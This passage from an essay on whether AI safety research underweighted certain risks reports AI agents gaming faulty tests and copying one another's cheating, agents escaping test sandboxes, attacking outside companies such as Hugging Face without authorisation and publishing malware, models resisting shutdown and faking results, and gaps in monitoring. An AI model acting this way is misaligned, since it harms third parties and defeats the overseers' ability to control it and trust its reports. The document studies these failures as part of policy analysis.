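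Chinese endorsement falls somewhere between these cases. Yao and Zhang probably didn't arrive at the concern alone, but they knew enough computer science to reject it if it seemed wrong, and their careers in Beijing didn't depend on approval from anyone in Berkeley. Chinese teams have since run their own tests of how models misbehave, and the results are new evidence even though the idea for the tests may be borrowed.

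### What happened when more countries joined

If the premise about other members is right, the dangers on international lists should change as more countries join the discussion. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments emphasised misuse, control and cybersecurity risks from frontier AI, and also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

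Two of the later lists come from expert reports. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, as the governments at Bletchley had asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), whose third lead writer was Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, sets out what technical researchers should work on. The most recent list comes from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23, 2026.

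| Meeting or document | Dangers close to the standard list | Other dangers | Main writers or hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse, control problems, cybersecurity | Harm to human rights, fairness and privacy | Governments, with Britain as host |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Biological and chemical misuse, cyberattack, loss of control | Criminal content, manipulation, unreliability, effects on jobs, loss of human autonomy | Writers mostly in Europe and North America |
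| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Biological and chemical misuse, cyberattack, loss of control, including over automated AI development | Sexual abuse images, harm to mental health, unreliable agents | Lead writers at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | Frontier models beyond human control, cyberattack | Power in the hands of a few companies, unequal access, poor performance in many languages | The United Nations and Barbados |

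Loss of control appears in some form in every row. The other dangers vary a good deal, and so does the influence of the contributors.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. But of the report's 33 named writers, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI gave an affiliation based outside Europe and North America, and two were independent. The published list of nominating countries doesn't include the United States, where many of the writers work, so panel membership is a poor guide to influence.

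The writers weren't all members of the core community. Some worked at organisations close to it, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Others included Sayash Kapoor, who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who found in a review with Gyevnar that most safety papers dealt with ordinary failures. Still, the panel could only comment on a draft, and the writers made changes "where appropriate". An adviser in Nairobi can more easily correct a paragraph about bias this way than get a new chapter on it added.

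The 2026 edition also covered fewer dangers than the 2025 report, which had discussed bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. That reason is sensible, but the change shows that a report with a wide range of advisers may still cover a narrow set of risks. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to data and computing power.

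The Singapore Consensus had more geographically balanced leadership. Of its 14 steering committee members, five worked in China, three in Singapore and six in North America. Participants came from 13 countries and included staff from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. But the document started from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, so it inherited many earlier decisions about what counted as a danger.

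None of the document's seven policy areas covers discrimination or job losses, partly because the document is limited to technical research. Two areas go beyond the usual company thresholds. One covers child safety and nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images, and the other covers mental health. Casper and Mindermann point to a sharp rise in abusive images and to suicides involving chatbots. Those incidents would have been a reason to widen the list even if everyone on the committee had worked in Berkeley.

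The international dialogues, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore consensus share many contributors, so their agreement about loss of control shouldn't count as three independent findings. All four conveners of the first International Dialogue sat on the Singapore committee. Bengio also chaired the report, and Russell, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to it. Casper helped write both the report and the consensus, and Mindermann advised Bengio on one before becoming a lead writer of the other.

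The focus of the summits changed more than that of the expert documents. At Seoul in 2024, companies including China's Zhipu promised to publish safety frameworks for advanced models. The Paris summit in 2025 focused more on inclusion, work and the environment, and the Delhi summit in February 2026 focused more on sharing the benefits of AI. Each host could set the agenda, so the change came partly from what France and India wanted from their summits.

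Bridgetown is the best test so far, because small states helped to lead it. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. In July, 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI had never taken part in a discussion of the subject. He also pointed to a brief in which the UN's scientific panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

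The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency. The usual fear in company safety policies is that a model will resist its own developer's attempt to shut it down, but a model that obeyed its developer perfectly could still be outside her government's control. Mottley wanted customers to be able to cut off a model too, so that her government could disconnect a foreign chatbot from its hospitals without waiting for a company in California.

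Practical gaps also received more attention than they had at Bletchley. A UN envoy quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) said that high-income countries had 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries had six. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips.

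The participants in Bridgetown added these dangers without dropping the older ones. They urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, and 32 states and the European Commission had already signed a similar call from Norway and Finland. This supports a modest version of the premise that a field with different members would have different priorities. People from small states gave more weight to access and dependence, but they were also concerned about loss of control.

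Campaigners at the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance chose a more radical list. In July, they called for AI that respects human rights, environmental limits and justice between generations. They were speaking about many of the countries whose governments later joined the discussion in Bridgetown. People's politics and occupations can evidently divide them as much as geography does.

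A large weakness of the comparison between summits is that AI changed between 2023 and 2026 along with the guest list. Models began to deceive testers and find serious software flaws, and leaders of AI companies gave public warnings, which Guterres cited. Loss of control may have stayed on the list of risks because the original participants had set the agenda, or because the danger had become easier to see.

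### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Even if all four premises were true and the hubs had caused the field to choose these risks, it wouldn't follow that the standard threat models were wrong. Treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is false is the genetic fallacy.

A researcher may believe in deceptive alignment because her housemates in Berkeley talked about it every evening. But where she lives doesn't affect whether a model meets the argument's three conditions, and someone outside her social circle can check whether it does.

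The origin of a consensus matters when people use it as evidence. If an organisation hires only applicants who already rank loss of control first, nearly all its staff will agree on that ranking whether it is right or wrong. Outsiders should give that agreement little weight, although the staff's experiments may deserve a lot. Anyone who relies on the opinion of "most safety researchers" has good reason to ask how those researchers were chosen.

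The same caution applies to the critics. A campaigner in Nairobi, an official in Tokyo who needs AI to cover a labour shortage, and a sociologist in London also learned their priorities from their surroundings. Each may have noticed a danger that the others missed, but the origins of their beliefs can't show which danger is largest. To find out whether a bad medical chatbot deserves more attention than it gets, someone has to count the patients it wrongly sends home.

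## Which risks were underweighted?

A risk is underweighted if more research on it would have prevented more harm than the same amount of work prevented elsewhere. Effort is well divided when one more researcher would reduce expected harm by the same amount on any of the risks. A field can divide its effort well even if it chose which risks to study for accidental reasons.

### Why a small share doesn't prove neglect

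A risk is underweighted if one more paper on it would prevent more expected harm than one more paper on the other risks, however many papers it already has. Total expected harm is lowest when one more paper would prevent the same amount of harm whichever researched risk it addressed.

In an invented example, researchers write 90 papers on risk A and 10 on risk B. Every 30 papers on A halve A's remaining harm, and every 10 papers on B halve B's. The table compares A with a small and a large version of B.

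| | Risk A | Risk B, if small | Risk B, if large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harm with no research | 1,000 | 80 | 800 |
| Expected harm now | 125 | 40 | 400 |
| Harm the next paper would prevent | 2.9 | 2.7 | 26.8 |

Paper counts alone can't show whether a risk was underweighted. Suppose there are 90 papers on risk A and 10 on risk B. If B is small, that split is about right, and the next paper should be on A. If B is large, another paper on B would do over nine times as much good as another on A.

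Nobody knows these curves for real AI risks, so the case for neglect has to rest on weaker signs that people can observe:

- **Outsiders raised the risk first.** This suggests that the core community's filters missed it, although outsiders also raise dangers that turn out to be small.
- **Harm came before research.** People got hurt while hardly anyone was studying the problem. A law or a recall might still have helped them more than a paper.
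- **Use is wide and study is thin.** Millions of people rely on a system in some way that few researchers examine, perhaps because nobody knows how to examine it.

### Where conference papers put their attention

*Whose Safety?* used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,182 of them as safety research. Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398), which adjusts a model's behaviour towards what its developers want. About 1% of the safety papers studied people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on systems already in use, and 0.4% audited one.

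The study also found very few papers on catastrophic risks. It counted 28, or 1.3% of the total: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous abilities, two on controlling models that may be working against their users, and one on biological risk.

*Whose Safety?* concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake, not on its severity. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions Black communities. But if safety researchers had ignored discrimination in order to study catastrophe, they should have produced more than 28 papers on it. Convenience better explains why both subjects were neglected. About 94% of the safety papers used automated measurements, which require only a model and some computing time. Studying patients requires a hospital's permission, and studying sabotage requires a realistic setting in which a model could commit it.

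The count leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the testing for dangerous abilities appears. Its deliberately narrow definition of safety also excludes most work on bias, which is counted as ethics. And an interpretability researcher may worry about deceptive alignment without saying so in her abstract. The figures therefore describe what peer-reviewed papers present, which is only part of the field's work.

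### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of this risk. Its six authors worked at institutions including Charles University in Prague, the universities of Montreal and Toronto, and ARIA, a British research agency.

The argument starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, but companies and states also need their work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, workers lose their wages and then their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could ask it to share the new wealth, but they would then depend on it for their income, which would give it power over them. All of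 this could happen even if no AI system plots against people and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

The idea wasn't new in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues trace parts of it to Bostrom in 2002, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in 2018, Christiano's account of slow failure, and ARCHES. People in the core community had therefore been describing something like it for two decades, and the community's training courses taught one version.

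Evidence is only beginning to appear, and it concerns individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations users submitted as feedback, though Sharma and colleagues warn that the mix of users may have changed.

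These are early signs of people handing over decisions, but letting a chatbot write one's love letters doesn't show that society is losing control of the economy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people who delegate their judgement to AI outcompete those who don't, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody holds. This link between personal delegation and a wider loss of control is still a conjecture.

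Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the whole scenario. He works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, so the scenario also has a critic in Prague. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Workers strike, parties campaign against unpopular technologies, and people change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that people may notice the process and still fail to stop it, because a company or country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Neither side has data on how strong the resistance would be, so Jedlička's criticism is a reason to consider the scenario less likely, but not to rule it out.

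Another objection, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the few dozen people who run the leading companies and states would have no obvious reason to let themselves lose power if their AI systems did what they wanted. On that view, most people could still lose their influence, but to other people rather than to AI.

Researchers have done little with the idea of gradual disempowerment so far. No company policy in METR's comparison has a threshold for it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to armed forces, but finds that it still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it. Early work on such a vague problem can be worth a great deal or nothing. Some of what they propose would take few resources, such as recording what share of large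 companies' decisions AI systems make, or how much of what people read and watch has a human author.

The risk is probably underweighted, and a better explanation than location is that a company can test a model before release but not what a society will be like after ten years of using it. Christiano described a version of the risk from San Francisco, so location doesn't explain why it is underweighted.

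### Power in a few hands

The standard list of risks covers outsiders misusing a company's AI at length, but it omits Bostrom's old worry that the creators of a superintelligence might keep it for themselves.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways AI could concentrate power. Income could slowly move from workers to a small number of investors, executives and officials. Or a small group could stage a coup, using AI systems in place of the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation it would otherwise need. The essay presents coups as more worrying because they would leave even fewer people in charge.

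Outsiders, including Guterres and the campaigners who addressed the UN in July 2026, have pressed this concern much harder than the core community has. The European code leaves each company to decide whether the risk applies to it.

A sceptic can argue that the risk could be enormous without being underweighted in AI research, and the argument is strong for the slow route but weaker for coups. Rich people and ambitious generals are old problems, and if the remedies are competition law, independent courts and armies that obey constitutions, another machine-learning paper would do little good. But some of the relevant questions about coups are technical. In the Beijing study of ten leading models, for example, some did harm out of loyalty to a particular user. Only someone with access to a model can check whether it would help its owner break the law, or whether a developer has secretly trained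 it to.

Researchers' employers explain this gap better than their location does. A safety team can easily propose a threshold for a terrorist who uses the company's model, but proposing one for the company's chief executive is much more awkward. Independent researchers have more freedom, but many depend on donors whose money comes from technology companies. Location may still affect how urgent the matter seems. An official in Barbados, where hospitals might run on a foreign model, sees the problem as a customer, while an engineer in San Francisco works for the supplier.

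### Agents that copy one another

Failures among many interacting systems, the subject of ARCHES, accounted for only 19 of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, or 0.9%.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows what single-system tests can miss. In 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents each had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

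One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Catching cheating solutions didn't stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheating solutions, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped a good deal, unless the system had already accepted the cheat.

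Part of the effect doesn't depend on seeing other agents cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. The agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission to cheat, however they learned of it.

Something similar happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find security flaws. Most of the agents were supposed to work separately, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they improvised a message board, shared discoveries, divided up the work and adopted goals from one another. One agent recognised that an attack on an outside company was unauthorised and paused, but carried on after another agent wrote "GO" on the board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports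 that about 1,200 agents used the board over one week.

Christiano replied to Critch that failures among many systems are really failures to align each one, and Vaid's results give this view some support. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Some of OpenAI's agents also read the message board and refused to take part. If every agent behaved this way, there would be no misbehavior to spread.

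But a developer has to know which models behave like that, and tests on isolated agents wouldn't have revealed the difference between 7% and 94%. That is a practical reason to study groups even if Christiano is right about where the fault lies. Vaid's experiments have limits, though. The first cheat was usually planted, every task was a programming problem, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

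Of the risks considered here, this one has the best technical case for being underweighted. Little had been published about it when the harm occurred, and cheap experiments quickly found large effects. Geography explains little of the neglect, since Critch raised the problem in Berkeley. Companies test the product they are about to release, which until recently was one model answering one person.

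### Less-used languages

The UN's scientific panel described gaps between languages, and these gaps affect safety as well as accuracy. The hospital chatbot might give a patient dangerous help in their own language, even if it would refuse the same request in English.

Safety measures can themselves cause harm. *Whose Safety?* cites papers from 2020 to 2025 which found that toxic-language filters, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that mistakes an ordinary phrase for abuse may silence the person who wrote it. The researchers published this work as ethics, although the faults lay in tools that safety teams use.

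People outside the core community, including the teams led by Sambasivan and Segun, raised the problem first and most persistently. None of the four standard threat models covers it.

The marginal argument for testing models in untested languages is strong because the early tests in a language are likely to be the most useful. Testers have looked for faults in models' English answers for years, so another thousand English questions will mostly turn up known problems. The first thousand questions in an untested language could reveal that a model gives bad advice about pregnancy or can't recognise a threat of suicide. Local nurses could grade the answers, and every developer could reuse the questions.

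However, companies that want customers in new countries have a reason to make their models work better in those countries' languages. General progress may fix many errors without any safety research. Some of the remaining errors may come from a shortage of written and recorded material, which is a job for people who build language resources. But companies have the least to gain from languages whose speakers are poor. Fluency may also improve before safety does, and people are more likely to trust a chatbot that speaks their language well.

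Geography explains more of the neglect of language-related risks than of any other risk. A tester in London can study a model's internal activity from her desk, but she can't judge its advice in a language she doesn't know, and she may never meet anyone who has received that advice. Who gets hired to test models also matters, because distance can't explain the neglect of African American English, which many people speak a few miles from Berkeley.

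### Emotional dependence on chatbots

The core community heard of this danger from Drexler in 2019 but didn't pursue it. By the time Strauss and colleagues reported finding no papers on it, families had sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) describes a later case in which a 17-year-old died by suicide in June 2025 after a chatbot had reportedly given him instructions. It also reports several wrongful-death lawsuits against chatbot companies. Those claims still have to be proved, and a suicide usually has more than one cause.

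Zhu and colleagues collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Trouble with self-control, which included dependence, relapse and attempts to cut down, was the largest group of concerns, at about 39% of the posts they sorted into themes. People join such forums because they are worried or in difficulty, so the figure doesn't measure how common these problems are among chatbot users.

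Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring how common it is. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Some users called the chatbot "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions. Low rates can still matter at scale. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 did serious harm, that would be 10,000 harmful conversations daily.

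Companies might not act on their own to stop their models from disempowering users. In one study, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Developers often use such ratings to train models, so a company that gives people what they like in the short term may be making these conversations more common.

The main doubt is whether chatbots cause loneliness and distress. People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or distressed, and some may feel better for it. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time, or change the chatbot for some of them and compare the results. Reading posts or transcripts isn't enough, and very few safety papers study people at all. Regulators might also do more good than researchers. China has already restricted companion services for minors, though the science is unsettled.

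Even with those doubts, there are clear signs that researchers neglected emotional dependence on AI. Many people were using the systems, but researchers had done little work on dependence before the lawsuits began. By July 2026 the Singapore Consensus had added mental health to its research priorities, which suggests that the technical community now recognizes the gap.

Distance is a weak explanation for the oversight, since many of the companies, users and lawsuits were American, and some of the companies had offices near the researchers who overlooked the problem. Commercial interest is part of the explanation, but universities missed the problem too. The standard way of ranking dangers probably mattered more, because a harm that affects one person at a time, slowly and with their apparent consent, looks minor next to an engineered pandemic.

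### The standard list's own record

Two of the dangers on the core community's list, cyberattack and loss of control, occurred together in 2026, which suggests that the community had not simply chosen badly.

OpenAI's case was the largest. During its July security tests, models escaped environments meant to be sealed off from the internet. They broke into OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the episode didn't affect its customers' data. One of its teams had noticed early signs in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant those signs were. OpenAI stopped some training, strengthened its monitoring and called the incident a "warning shot".

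Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, and later a fourth, from January. An outside testing company had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that there was no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

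In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it later concluded that the models had explained away good evidence to the contrary and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

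Further cases came out over the following weeks. Meta said one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI disclosed more incidents from outside firms' tests of its models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results.

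These events are a success for the people who had warned about loss of control, because models took harmful actions against real companies without any human directing them to, and technical barriers failed to stop them. The core community had also trained people who could investigate. METR and Redwood Research examined the OpenAI case, and METR agreed to examine Anthropic's.

The incidents strongly support the 2016 account of reward hacking, but give much less support to the 2019 account of a model that conceals a long-term goal. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test, much like the cleaning robot that covers up a mess. Many already had the right answer and kept attacking because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. People were able to stop the systems, so the question of extinction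 remains open.

A threat model on the standard list can still get too little of the right work. Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted the same threat model, but each left an important gap in its testing or monitoring. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution, and its tests before release didn't warn it of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI had monitors that would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on the relevant tests.

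The record on weapons misuse is much harder to judge. If nobody uses AI to start an epidemic, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

### Did other communities underweight loss of control?

The same test applies to the field's critics and to governments. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Japan's second basic plan, published the same month as the break-in, didn't list loss of control. In 2024, few AI researchers in a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named it as their greatest worry.

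None of this proves that the researchers were wrong, since they had to name a single worry and many may have taken several others seriously. Their judgement in 2025 should also be measured against the evidence available then. That evidence included experiments in which models resisted shutdown, but models had not yet broken into other companies on this scale.

By September 2026 that excuse was gone, yet the BRICS leaders still promised no restraint. MK accepts that people may doubt predictions of extinction, but argues that governments shouldn't wait for the worst case when failures keep happening. He wants India to propose a slowdown in which frontier companies would let independent evaluators see their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree in advance which abilities would trigger more testing or a temporary halt.

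Extra effort could have achieved more in some countries than in others. A health official in Lusaka could have done almost nothing about an unreleased model in San Francisco, and would have helped more people by checking the software in her own clinics. Officials in Beijing regulate companies that build advanced models, and Tokyo has an institute that tests AI systems, so a few more specialists in containing agents would probably have been worth hiring in both cities. At least four of the 2026 incidents involved ordinary errors in how an outside tester had set up its systems, which a competent engineer in any country could learn to look for.

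AI ethics researchers are in a similar position. Those who dismissed loss of control as a distraction were wrong about the danger, but they may have been right to work on biased hiring software, because they had the skills for it and few safety researchers were going to do it.

### The verdicts

The table gives a verdict on each of the five candidates, and on loss of control as people outside the core community treated it.

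| Risk | Signs of neglect | Underweighted? | What best explains the neglect | Did geography matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Little research; no company threshold | Probably, with low confidence | Companies can't test for it before release, and the concept is still vague | Hardly |
| Concentration of power | Outsiders pressed it hardest | Yes for technical work on coups; unclear for the slow route | Employers and donors would have to examine themselves | Partly: it looks more urgent from countries that buy AI than from those that sell it |
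| Failures among many agents | Harm came while research was thin | Yes | Companies tested one model at a time | No |
| Weaker safety in less-used languages | Outsiders raised it first; study is thin | Yes | Few testers speak the languages or meet the users | Yes, along with who gets hired |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Wide use, thin study, lawsuits before research | Yes, though cause and effect are uncertain | Slow harm to individuals ranks low, and users like the product | No |
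| Loss of control, outside the core community | Incidents came before most governments acted | Yes where governments could test or regulate advanced models; no for most others | Officials saw it as distant, and companies kept the relevant models private | Partly: few countries had advanced models of their own |
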